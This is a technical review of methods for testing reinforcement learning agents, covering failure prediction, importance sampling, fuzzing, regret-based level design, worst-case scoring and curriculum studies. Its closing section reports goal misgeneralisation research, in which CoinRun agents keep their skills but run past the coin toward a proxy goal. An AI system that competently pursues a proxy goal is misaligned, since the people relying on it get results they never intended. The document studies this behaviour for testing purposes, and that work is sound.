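Finding a failure doesn't show how common failures are. If a tester picks hard levels, the agent will fail much more often in those tests than in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to failures on levels that the tester picked more often than they normally occur.

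Let d(x) be how often level x occurs in the training distribution, and q(x) how often the tester chooses it. After n tests, the estimated failure rate is

r̂ = (1/n) × the sum over tests of cᵢ · d(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if the agent failed test i and 0 if it passed. On average, the estimate is correct for any q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. The choice of q affects only how much the estimate varies.

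Uesato and colleagues prove that the best choice is

q(x) = d(x) · √f(x) / Z

where f(x) is the true failure probability and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The square root appears because the variance depends on the sum of d(x)² · f(x)/q(x) over all levels, and this q makes that sum as small as possible. In practice, the tester has to use the predictor's estimate of f.

For example, suppose an agent fails 1 percent of levels with probability 0.01 and all other levels with probability 0.000001.

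| | Hard levels | Other levels |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the training distribution | 1% | 99% |
| Failure probability | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Square root of that probability | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Share × square root | 0.00100 | 0.00099 |
| Share of the tests | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Weight of one failure | 0.0199 | 1.99 |

With importance sampling, about half the tests go to the hard 1 percent. The true failure rate is about 0.000101. The variance per test is 0.000101 with random testing and 0.00000395 with importance sampling, so the tester needs roughly 25 times fewer episodes for the same precision, or about 4,000 instead of 100,000.

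Choosing levels in proportion to f rather than its square root would put 99 percent of the tests on the hard levels. The variance would then equal that of random testing, because one failure on any of the other levels would count as 101 failures.

Estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 percent confidence, took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These gains, of about 14 and 34 times, are much smaller than the gains in search because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first. Using the estimates to select one of the 50 humanoid versions produced a choice more than three times as reliable as the one made by random testing.

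### Making a level harder step by step

Picking the worst of many random levels works less well when very hard levels are rare. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents INDAGO, a tool that instead takes a level and makes it harder. INDAGO trains a failure predictor on the training log and uses one of two search methods.

Hill climbing makes several small changes to a level, keeps the version with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until time runs out. The agent runs only after this search ends. To choose each change, INDAGO calculates which setting most affects the prediction and moves it in the direction that makes failure more likely. For example, an agent that has learned to park from a position where it once failed may fail again if the car starts facing the opposite way. A genetic algorithm works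 on a whole population of levels and also combines parts of two levels.

Biagiola and Tonella compared the methods on a parking task, a walking humanoid and a driving task. The table shows the average number of failures in 100 tests. Both INDAGO searches started from levels that the agent had failed during training.

| Task | Random | Worst of many random levels | Hill climbing | Genetic algorithm |
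|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1 | 13 | 13 | 27 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Driving | 1 | 5 | 11 | 42 |

The predictor helped even when it was inaccurate. In parking, only 24 percent of the held-out levels it classed as failures were failures in the log.

The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but many of them were alike. Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failed runs by the path the car or robot took, and scored each method from 0 (all failures in one group) to 100 (failures spread evenly across groups). In driving, the genetic algorithm scored 13 and hill climbing scored 87. A developer fixing the agent may learn more from hill climbing's 11 failures than from the genetic algorithm's 42. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) therefore extends INDAGO with a second search objective that rewards levels that differ from one another.

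A predictor has little to learn from when the log contains few failures, but near misses can help. Biagiola and Tonella trained a second set of agents on easier levels and built a predictor of how close each agent came to failing, measured in driving, for example, by how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. With hill climbing, this predictor found 12 failures on the humanoid and 10 in driving, compared with 3 each for the ordinary predictor. It made no difference in parking, where the measure was the length of the episode, which may only reflect how far the car started from its spot.

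The tester also decides what counts as a failure. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) searches for episodes in which a team of agents shares its reward unevenly, for instance because one service robot stands idle while the others work. Its search combines the measured fairness of past episodes with a predictor of fairness and a measure of how uncertain the agents' choices are.

### Searching without a training log

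A tester who receives a trained agent may not have its training log. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) doesn't need one. It adapts fuzzing, a method of testing software with random inputs and altered copies of them. The program keeps a pool of levels and records how much the agent's return changes when each level is slightly altered. It then picks levels from the pool, favouring those where the return changed a lot, alters them again and runs the agent on them. An altered level joins the pool if it lowers the return, or if the agent passes through a sequence of states unlike those in earlier tests.

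The main feature of MDPFuzz, its search for unfamiliar sequences, doesn't seem to help. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) rewrote the program and tested it on seven tasks, with and without this feature. Both versions found more failures than random testing on six tasks and about as many on the seventh. The simpler version found at least as many failures as the full one on every task, and 175 percent more on ACAS Xu, a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

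Mazouni and Gotlieb also found serious bugs in the original code. For one task, the program stored each episode's final state instead of its initial state, so many later tests began with the task already over. They reproduced the published advantage on that task only with the bugs in place, which suggests that the bugs affected the original results.

Fuzzing also has trouble when the return is a poor measure of how close the agent came to failing. In CartPole, every successful episode earns the same return, whether the pole barely moved or almost fell. Prior Random Testing, the method introduced in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026), therefore uses neither returns nor a failure predictor. It starts with the levels a person would expect to be hardest, such as a CartPole level in which the cart and pole are already moving fast, and spreads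 later tests evenly over the rest of the range.

To spread the tests out, the method picks the value farthest from any earlier test. Suppose a setting runs from 0 to 1 and the tester has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test is at 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test. The one after that is at 0.5, which is 0.2 from both 0.3 and 0.7. With several settings, the method chooses a value for one setting at a time, and after each choice it considers only the earlier tests with similar values.

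This procedure tests the ends of each range early, which suits tasks where extreme values are hardest. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, the hardest start is expected to be in the middle of the range, so Lin and colleagues shift the early tests there.

The table shows the average number of tests needed to find the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
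|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58 to 87 percent fewer tests than random testing. It was less effective in Mountain Car because the failures were some distance from where they were expected. MDPFuzz did well there because the return falls with every extra step, so slow successes help it find failures.

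The count of 96 tests for MDPFuzz seems to exclude the 2,000 successful episodes that Lin and colleagues gave it as a starting pool. Running 2,000 random levels would alone have had about a 67 percent chance of showing a failure. If every episode is counted, Prior Random Testing probably needed fewer than MDPFuzz in Mountain Car too.

### Predicting the whole episode with DreamTest

INDAGO's predictor estimates the probability of failure directly from a description of the level. It doesn't use most of the training log, which also records what the agent observed and did at every step. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model on these records and uses it to simulate the whole episode before deciding whether to test a level.

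From the description of a level, the model generates a starting state. At each step, it predicts the agent's next action, the new situation, the probability that the episode ends there, and the probability that such an ending would be a failure. Unlike the video simulators for robots, it doesn't run the policy, because it has learned to imitate the agent as well as the environment. The failure score of one simulated episode is

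s = the sum over steps t of P(the episode ends at t) × P(failure, if it ends at t)

If the model predicts a 20 percent chance that the episode ends at step 50, and a 90 percent chance that an ending there would be a failure, step 50 adds 0.18 to the score. DreamTest averages the score over several simulated episodes of the same level. A search method then uses these averages to pick levels for the real simulator.

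Xu and colleagues used the same three types of task as Biagiola and Tonella. Each method proposed 50 levels, and the researchers counted only novel failures, which are those on levels not already recorded as failed in the training log. The table compares the best combination of DreamTest and a search method against the best combination that used another predictor. Both combinations averaged the predictions of ten separately trained models.

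| Task | DreamTest | Best alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% |

The humanoid gain was not statistically significant. The comparison also uses the best search method for each task, chosen after seeing the results, whereas a tester would have to choose one beforehand. The choice matters because with a genetic algorithm in driving, DreamTest found 3.8 novel failures, compared with 6.7 for the best alternative. Simply ranking 3,000 random levels by their scores was more dependable, and with this method DreamTest found more novel failures than every other predictor on all three tasks.

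DreamTest's advantage over random testing is harder to judge in driving. When Xu and colleagues reran levels from the driving log with the final agent, it failed 12.8 percent of them. At that rate, it should fail about six of fifty random levels, but random testing found fewer than one failure. The random tracks were probably easier than those in the log, so DreamTest's advantage may partly reflect the difference in tracks.

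Simulating the episode helped most where failure depends on what happens during it. Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with a version that used the same trained model but judged each level without simulating the episode. They scored both on how well they ranked failing levels above passing ones. In driving, removing the simulation lowered the score from 0.393 to 0.177, while random ranking would score about 0.115. On the humanoid, the score barely changed, from 0.210 to 0.205, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

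### Stale labels and replayed failures

A training log records how the agent performed at the time, so a level that it once failed may be easy for the final agent. Xu and colleagues call this label staleness and checked for it by rerunning levels from the logs with the final agents. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Task | Share of all results that changed | Share of recorded failures that the final agent passed |
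|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2.0% | about 60% |
| Humanoid | 7.9% | about 59% |
| Driving | 10.0% | about 38% |

The problem looks small in the middle column because most levels in the log are successes that remained successes. The last column matters more for failure search because the predictor has to learn from recorded failures, and INDAGO's best searches start from them.

On the humanoid, 439 failures became passes, but 406 passes became failures. Numbers this close could be largely due to chance, because the same starting pose can lead to different results in that simulator. The evidence of improvement is clearer for parking, where 71 failures became passes and 20 passes became failures.

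A tester can rerun the held-out levels with the final agent before judging a predictor, which avoids misleading results from outdated labels. When Xu and colleagues did this, DreamTest still ranked failures best on average, so outdated labels don't explain its advantage.

A search that starts from recorded failures can return those same failures, so a count of all the failures it finds may include ones that were already known. With a genetic algorithm, DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 driving tests, but 33.0 of them were exact copies from the log. The 42 failures in INDAGO's driving test also came from a genetic algorithm that started from recorded failures, so that figure may include copies.

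Excluding exact copies still lets in near-copies. Xu and colleagues count a level as new if any setting differs after rounding to four decimal places, so a level with a very slightly sharper bend would qualify. They therefore also group the failures by how the agent behaved. In the driving task, DreamTest's novel failures covered an average of only 1.1 groups when it used the genetic algorithm, compared with 4.8 when it ranked random levels.

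On the parking task, Biagiola and Tonella found that replaying recorded failures produced 31 failures in 100 tests, more than either INDAGO search. They recommend using both replay and search, which a tester can do fairly by reporting old and new failures separately.

### Failures that weaker versions never showed

The main weakness of a predictor trained on earlier versions is that the final agent may fail in ways that those versions never did. Suppose early versions of a driving agent are too slow to skid, but the final one is fast enough to skid on long, gentle bends. The log contains many successes on such bends, so the predictor will rate them as safe.

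Suppose that in the earlier sampling example, besides the known hard levels, another 1 percent of levels also fail with probability 0.01, but the predictor gives them a failure probability of only 0.000001. These levels would get about 0.5 percent of the tests, half their share under random testing. In 1,000 tests, the tester would run about five of them and have a 95 percent chance of seeing none fail. The estimated failure rate would typically be near 0.0001, half the true rate of 0.0002.

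A search for single failures would be even less likely to find the gentle bends. A sample of 1,000 random levels almost always includes at least one from the known hard group, which would look worse than any gentle bend, so the tester would keep finding the same kind of failure.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier agents. To check their estimated failure rates, they ran 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. The estimates approached the measured rates, so the predictors did not miss a large share of the failures on these two tasks. Few testers could run that many episodes, and the method is meant to make doing so unnecessary.

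Other precautions take less effort. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random tests' results if they include several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. Their failure predictor for the humanoid also tends to give higher failure probabilities to poses far from any in its training data, which makes the tester more likely to try them. Prior Random Testing is another option because it spreads tests evenly without relying on earlier failures.

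The rerun levels suggest that the problem is real but can't show how large it is. In parking, about 30 percent of the levels the final agent failed were ones an earlier version had passed. Some of these may be new kinds of failure, but the earlier version may have passed others by luck, since agents act partly at random during training.

### Rare conditions and unfamiliar ones

Most of these failures occur within the training distribution. Uesato and colleagues drew test levels only from the distribution the agent had trained on. Biagiola and Tonella applied the same limits to test levels as to training levels, so a driving track could not have a sharper turn than the training rules allowed. An agent that fails such a level has a weakness in conditions it was meant to handle.

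This makes the failures easier to interpret, because a condition missing from training can't explain them. When Biagiola and Tonella trained the agents further on the levels they had failed, the agents learned to succeed, so the levels were not impossible. But even if such a search finds no failures, the agent may not cope with a new type of road or a different robot body.

The same caution applies to DreamTest's five test sets that Xu and colleagues describe as out of distribution. Three are extreme parts of a larger pool: the 20 percent and 5 percent of humanoid poses with the most unusual torso height, and the 20 percent of tracks with the most total curvature. If the pool comes from the same generator as the training levels, the situations in these sets are rare but in distribution. The two parking sets are more plausibly out of distribution, since one uses target spots absent from the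 training data and the other uses starting positions beyond the trained range.

DreamTest predicted failures about as well for starting positions beyond the trained range as it did in distribution, but much less well for new target spots. Given one parking level that the agent fails and one that it passes, DreamTest gave the failing level the higher score about 82 percent of the time in distribution, 81 percent for the new starting positions and 63 percent for the new target spots. Guessing would give 50 percent. A possible reason is that position is an ordered quantity that a model can extrapolate, while a new target spot may be closer to a new category.

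To find out-of-distribution failures, a tester has to search beyond the training range. Biagiola and Tonella describe an earlier study in which Ruderman and colleagues changed mazes step by step according to how the agent performed, and reached mazes that the training generator could not have produced. Running the agent at every step takes more computation than predicting the result, but the search then doesn't depend on predictions that may be wrong outside the training range. The tester also has to filter out impossible levels. Another option is to search for high regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible one, instead of failure.

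Lin and colleagues widened the starting ranges of CartPole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car for their tests. The failures they found are out of distribution only if the agents had not also trained on the wider ranges. A report of a failure search should therefore state both the training range and the range searched.

Estimating a failure rate outside the training distribution is harder than finding a failure there, because the tester has to specify how often each new condition will occur. Importance sampling can help if the levels stay the same and only their frequencies change. In the sampling example, suppose hard levels make up 5 percent of the total in the agent's new environment instead of 1 percent. The tester can reweight the existing results, which raises the estimated failure rate from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,000. But the tester can't use those results to estimate the failure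 rate on new levels that the tests could never have included.

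## Choosing test levels by how far the agent falls short of the best possible

A search for failures goes wrong when it can reach impossible levels. Because no agent can complete them, a search for the lowest score, or for the highest output of a failure predictor, tends to end there. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes two cases. In one, a program that learned to lower an agent's reward built mazes with no path to the goal. In the other, a program could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and once the researchers stopped limiting its force, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

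Regret avoids this by comparing the agent with the best possible policy:

regret(π, level) = best possible return in the level − return of π in the level

| | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Level B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Searching for the lowest score picks level A, where no policy could do better, while searching for the highest regret picks level B, where a better policy would score 0.4 higher. If only reaching the goal earns reward, an impossible level has zero regret.

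This is difficult because a tester has to know the best possible return. A path-finding program can calculate it for a small maze, but nobody knows it for a walking robot on rough ground. Most methods for estimating the best possible return come from work on training, where researchers use regret to decide what an agent should practise next.

### A second agent as the yardstick

Dennis and colleagues call this use unsupervised environment design. A generator sets an environment's free parameters, such as the positions of walls, to propose levels to a learning agent. Random sampling is the simplest generator. Their own method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, and calls the main agent the protagonist:

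1. The generator builds a level by placing the agent, the goal and the walls.
2. Both agents play several episodes in it.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

An impossible level gives both agents zero reward, so the generator gains nothing from it. If faster solutions earn more reward, the generator gains most from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails. In a hand-designed labyrinth that none of the agents had seen, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 40 percent of trials. Agents trained on levels generated to minimise their score succeeded in 10 percent, and agents trained on random levels never succeeded.

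To use PAIRED for testing, a tester would freeze the protagonist and train only the generator and the antagonist. The resulting failures should be fairly simple and so easier to diagnose, and the antagonist's success proves that each level is possible. But the search can't find weaknesses that both agents share, and luck can inflate the regret estimate. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a level can be completed, and each agent plays it four times. The antagonist's best return will be 1 about 94 percent of the time, while the protagonist's returns will average 0.5. The estimated regret will then average about 0.44, although no policy could average more than 0.5.

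Samvelyan used a related method, MADRID, to test TiZero, an already trained agent that plays simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and keeps an archive of starting situations, sorted by the cell the ball is in and by which of several reference policies TiZero is compared with. It repeatedly alters a situation, estimates TiZero's regret against the reference policy, and keeps the new version if the regret is higher. Because each cell has its own place in the archive, a severe weakness in one cell doesn't displace weaknesses found in others. One failure it found involved the offside rule.

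### Replaying and editing levels

Training a generator is difficult, and two simpler methods do without one. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) scores the levels an agent has already played and returns to some of them. The chance of replaying a level is

P = (1 − ρ) · P_score + ρ · P_stale

P_score favours levels with high scores, P_stale favours levels the agent has not played for a long time, and ρ sets the balance between them. P_stale matters in training because scores go out of date as the agent learns. A tester with a frozen agent can set ρ to zero, which leaves a ranking of random levels by estimated regret. This ranking takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. The method creates no levels, so it can only find those that random sampling produces (*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, 2021).

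*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, a method that also edits levels. It takes a level with high estimated regret, makes a few small changes, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the new level if its estimated regret is also high. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL produced mazes with more walls and longer solutions than the other methods did. Agents trained with ACCEL solved nearly every trial in a set of unfamiliar mazes, while agents trained with prioritised replay solved less than 80 percent.

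In testing, ACCEL could reach hard levels that random sampling almost never produces. It would also record each edit, so a developer could compare a level the agent passed with a nearly identical one it failed. The method assumes that small edits change regret only a little, but this can be false, as it was for the slightly rotated bottle in *WorldFailBench*.

### Estimates that miss the hardest levels

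Prioritised replay and ACCEL have no second agent, so they estimate regret from the agent's own forecasts. Many agents learn a value function V(o), which predicts the return from observation o onward. One estimate, Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), uses the highest return the agent has ever had in the level, R_max, in place of the best possible return:

MaxMC = (1/T) × the sum over steps t of (R_max − V(oₜ))

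The other, positive value loss (PVL), measures how often and by how much events turned out better than forecast:

δₜ = Rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

PVL = (1/T) × the sum over steps t of max(0, the sum over k ≥ t of (γλ)^(k−t) · δₖ)

T is the episode length, Rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is the discount on later rewards, and λ is a further discount on later surprises.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked both estimates in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot uses a laser distance sensor to steer around obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC tended to be slightly higher on levels the robot solved more often, although regret should be lower on those levels. PVL was somewhat better at identifying levels the robot solved only sometimes, but it varied so much that many levels the robot had mastered also scored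 highly. During training, agents already solved an average of 84 to 97 percent of the levels these methods had stored for practice.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the forecasts are poor because the robot senses so little of its surroundings. Their alternative, which Mitsides and colleagues adopted for DiCode because of these findings, needs only the agent's success rate p:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

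The first factor is how often the agent gets a successful attempt to learn from, and the second is how much room it has to improve. Their product averaged 0.22 for levels chosen this way, close to the maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for the levels stored by the other methods.

For testing, learnability has a serious gap. The table assumes that success earns 1 and failure 0, and that the agent's forecasts are accurate.

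| Level | p | True regret | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, but the agent never solves it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent solves it half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The agent always solves it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row contains the levels a tester most wants to find, but neither score distinguishes them from impossible levels. This does less harm in training, because an agent learns little from a level it never solves. A tester who can check whether a level is solvable should discard the impossible ones and rank the rest by 1 − p. Rutherford and colleagues tried this as a training method, and it was the only method to match learnability in both of their main tests in JaxNav. Without the solvability check, it did badly because it kept choosing impossible levels.

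Solvable levels can also be rare. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) combines random levels with random instructions, and many of the pairs make no sense, such as an instruction to open a red door in a level with no doors. When an agent completes only part of an instruction, one of the paper's edits turns that part into a new task, which is therefore known to be possible. A tester could use such tasks to test other agents. A tester could also take R_max from a group of agents, so success by any of them shows that the level is possible.

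Learnability also assumes that each episode either succeeds or fails and that the level involves no chance. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return when outcomes are not simply success or failure. But in a level where chance decides the outcome, the variance would be high even for a perfect agent.

### Scoring an agent on its own worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues also proposed a test that doesn't depend on a few hand-designed levels. It uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes:

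1. Draw 10,000 random levels and keep only solvable ones, drawing more as needed.
2. Run the agent for 10 episodes on each.
3. Find the α percent of levels on which it did worst.
4. Run it again on those levels and report the average success rate.

In JaxNav with one robot, agents from all the training methods performed similarly on average over all levels (α = 100 percent). On their worst levels, the agents trained on learnable levels did better than those from the standard methods. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues similarly found that ACCEL and prioritised replay were about equal on average, but ACCEL did better on the worst problems.

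Step 4 needs the second run because some levels look hard only through bad luck. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on every level and plays each one four times. By chance, it fails all four episodes on 6.25 percent of the levels and three of four on another 25 percent. The quarter of levels with the worst results then has an apparent success rate of 0.19, although the agent's true success rate on them is 0.5.

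### Fourteen curricula on five robots

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, October 2026) compared 14 curricula, or rules for choosing training levels, on five simulated four-legged robots, with five training runs per curriculum on each robot (350 in total). Eight numbers describe a level: slope, stair height and width, gap width, block height and size, and bump height and spacing. The policy receives no information about the terrain. It succeeds if the robot doesn't fall and finishes at least a set distance from the start, about one metre adjusted for the robot's size.

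The main test on random terrain used 2,048 levels with every feature reduced to a quarter of full strength. On three of the robots, no method solved more than 5 percent of levels at full strength. A second test used seven held-out types of terrain: stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and random blocks. Each type came in four strengths, with 64 examples of each.

In 7 of the 28 held-out combinations of type and strength, the main feature exceeds the full training range. For example, trenches are 10 to 20 centimetres wide, while training gaps reached only 6 centimetres. Many of the other combinations, such as a gentle slope with no other feature, are levels that the random generator could nearly produce but almost never would. The average therefore mixes extrapolation with rare and recombined conditions.

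Gilewicz and colleagues also improved the worst-level score. They ran two sets of four episodes on every level, used the first set to pick the worst 25 percent of levels, and scored the agent on those levels using the second. They then swapped the sets and averaged the two results, a method called cross-fitting. In a simulation where the true success rate was 0.5 on every level, it gave a score of 0.49.

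Cross-fitting removes the bias from bad luck but leaves the score too high, because some of the levels picked as worst are not the hard ones. Suppose an agent succeeds 60 percent of the time on a quarter of the levels and 90 percent of the time on the rest. With four episodes per level, only about 61 percent of the levels picked as worst would be the hard ones. The cross-fitted score would be about 0.72, compared with a true value of 0.60 and an uncorrected score of 0.53. This may have happened with the robot W01-TEK. Agents trained on uniformly random levels scored 84.5 percent on all its random test levels and 84.6 percent on the supposed worst quarter. More episodes per level would show whether the levels were about equally hard.

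To test whether choosing levels adaptively helps, the researchers included two controls in which the choice of levels doesn't depend on the agent's results. One trains the agent only on easy levels, with features at a tenth of full strength, and the other trains it on random levels of mixed difficulty. The table shows success rates in percent, first on random terrain and then on held-out terrain.

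| Robot | Uniform random levels | Easy levels only | Mixed difficulty | Best of 11 adaptive curricula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 84.5; 52.5 | 90.2; 55.4 | 89.9; 58.5 | 91.2; 59.0 |
| Go1 | 34.9; 30.2 | 61.6; 38.6 | 61.2; 42.5 | 64.0; 45.8 |
| Go2 | 20.0; 20.4 | 33.2; 23.8 | 25.9; 27.4 | 34.1; 33.4 |
| Barkour | 20.9; 22.3 | 59.5; 28.3 | 36.4; 34.2 | 60.1; 45.2 |
| Spot | 14.9; 9.9 | 14.1; 8.0 | 16.2; 11.8 | 17.9; 23.2 |

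On random terrain, easy levels alone provide most of the best adaptive curriculum's gain over uniform training, about 92 percent on Go1 and about 98 percent on Barkour. Spot is the exception, but all 14 methods were within 3.8 points of one another there.

Adaptive choice seems to help more on held-out terrain. The last column exaggerates this because it shows the best of 11 methods for each robot, chosen after the fact. ACCEL alone is a fairer comparison, and it beat mixed difficulty by 2.6 to 6.0 points on four robots and was 1 point behind on W01-TEK. So the easy start explains most of the gain on familiar terrain, and the curriculum itself probably helps modestly on held-out terrain.

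Uniform training did badly even on levels from its own training distribution, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain its poor results. On Go1, agents trained this way solved only 3.9 percent of new full-strength levels. Agents trained only on easy levels solved 13.2 percent, although these levels were far out of distribution for them. Many full-strength levels are probably too hard for an agent to learn anything from early in training.

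The study also gives mixed evidence on how to score levels. Its setup favours PVL, because during training the value function receives a terrain scan that the policy doesn't. Replacing PVL with learnability in prioritised replay raised success on held-out terrain for all five robots, most clearly for Barkour and Spot. The same replacement in a version of ACCEL lowered success for four of the five.

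Raw success rates also don't show how much an agent could still improve. Some test commands make the robot turn so much that, even if it follows them perfectly, it can't get far enough from its start to succeed. Gilewicz and colleagues estimate that this limits success to about 70 percent for Go1 and 95 percent for Barkour. Their best agents had similar scores on random terrain, 64.0 percent for Go1 and 60.1 percent for Barkour, but Go1's score was about 6 points below its limit and Barkour's was about 35 points below.

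### Levels chosen against one agent

Levels selected for one agent's high regret are a poor basis for comparing that agent with others. Suppose agents A, B and C are equally good. Each always fails a particular 10 percent of solvable levels, and the agents' failures are independent of each other. On the levels that A fails, A scores 0 while B and C score 90 percent. If the tester adds an equal number of levels that B fails, A and B both score 45 percent, but C still scores 90 percent and looks twice as good. Pooling failed levels is fair only if every agent in the comparison contributes equally. Samvelyan's football situations have the same limitation, because in each one some reference policy does better than TiZero. TiZero's results there can't show whether it or the reference policy is the better player overall.

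The worst-level score treats agents more evenly because each one faces its own worst levels. But two agents with the same score may have failed on different levels. Rutherford and colleagues also compare agents level by level on one shared random set, and count how many levels each agent solves more often than the other. Gilewicz and colleagues add a check for whether the differences could be due to chance. With 40 episodes per level, two identical policies that each succeed half the time would still differ by about 9 percentage points per level on average. The comparison shows that two agents have different strengths only if they differ by more than such a reference value.

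Even the list of solvable levels can depend on which agents are compared. Gilewicz and colleagues count a level as solvable for a robot if any of the 70 agents trained for that robot completes it at least once. By this standard, only about half of Go2's full-strength levels are solvable. If a better agent were added and solved some of the other levels, those levels would enter the test and the earlier agents' scores would fall, even though their policies had not changed. A tester can avoid this by using agents outside the comparison to fix the list in advance, and publishing the list with the results.

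## Tests that separate a wrong goal from a lost skill

Regret shows how far an agent falls short, but not why. In unfamiliar conditions, an agent may act incompetently, for example by getting stuck against a wall, or it may competently head for the wrong place. Both failures can produce the same low score, so testers have to design tests that tell them apart.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that keep their skills in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. They call this goal misgeneralisation and think it could be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to cause much worse results.

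The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which developers give a system an imperfect version of the goal they intended. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is exactly right. The system only has to learn a proxy goal, meaning one that earned reward in training because it coincided with the intended goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

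CoinRun is a Procgen game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and avoids obstacles and enemies on its way to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only reward. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated levels and tested them with the coin at a random reachable place.

The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They still got through the obstacles, so they had kept their skill, but they behaved as if their goal was to move right.

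The researchers recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralisation when it reached the end but missed the coin. Reaching the end takes skill, so incompetence alone can't explain the second outcome. However, they counted capability failures under the training conditions, so the count doesn't show how often agents died in the test levels.

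An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often a policy would collect the coin if it could not see it. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than such a policy would, so they seem not to have ignored it completely.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin at a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. This is good evidence that the original agents could have learned to go for the coin, but their training did too little to teach them to.

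### Moving right or going to the wall

Moving the coin showed that the agents had learned a proxy goal, but not which one. They might have learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The agent's value function predicted the most future reward just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training, and its predictions barely changed when a coin was visible. A tester who had looked only at the value function would have concluded that the agent had a different goal, reaching the wall.

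### Distinguishing levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines which levels can reveal a proxy goal. In one example, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. This is the case when the cheese is in the corner.
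- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than C.

The word "some" matters because it admits levels that are poor tests. If walls cut off the corner, no policy can reach it, so every policy is equally good at the proxy goal, including those that avoid the cheese. Such a level formally counts as distinguishing if the mouse can reach the cheese, but an agent that fails there has no chance to show that it was heading for the corner.

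A better test uses levels where the mouse can reach both the corner and the cheese, and records whether it reaches each one. If the mouse goes to the corner and leaves the cheese, it has kept its skill but pursued the proxy goal. If it reaches neither, it has probably lost its skill, although it may be pursuing a proxy goal that the tester hasn't considered.

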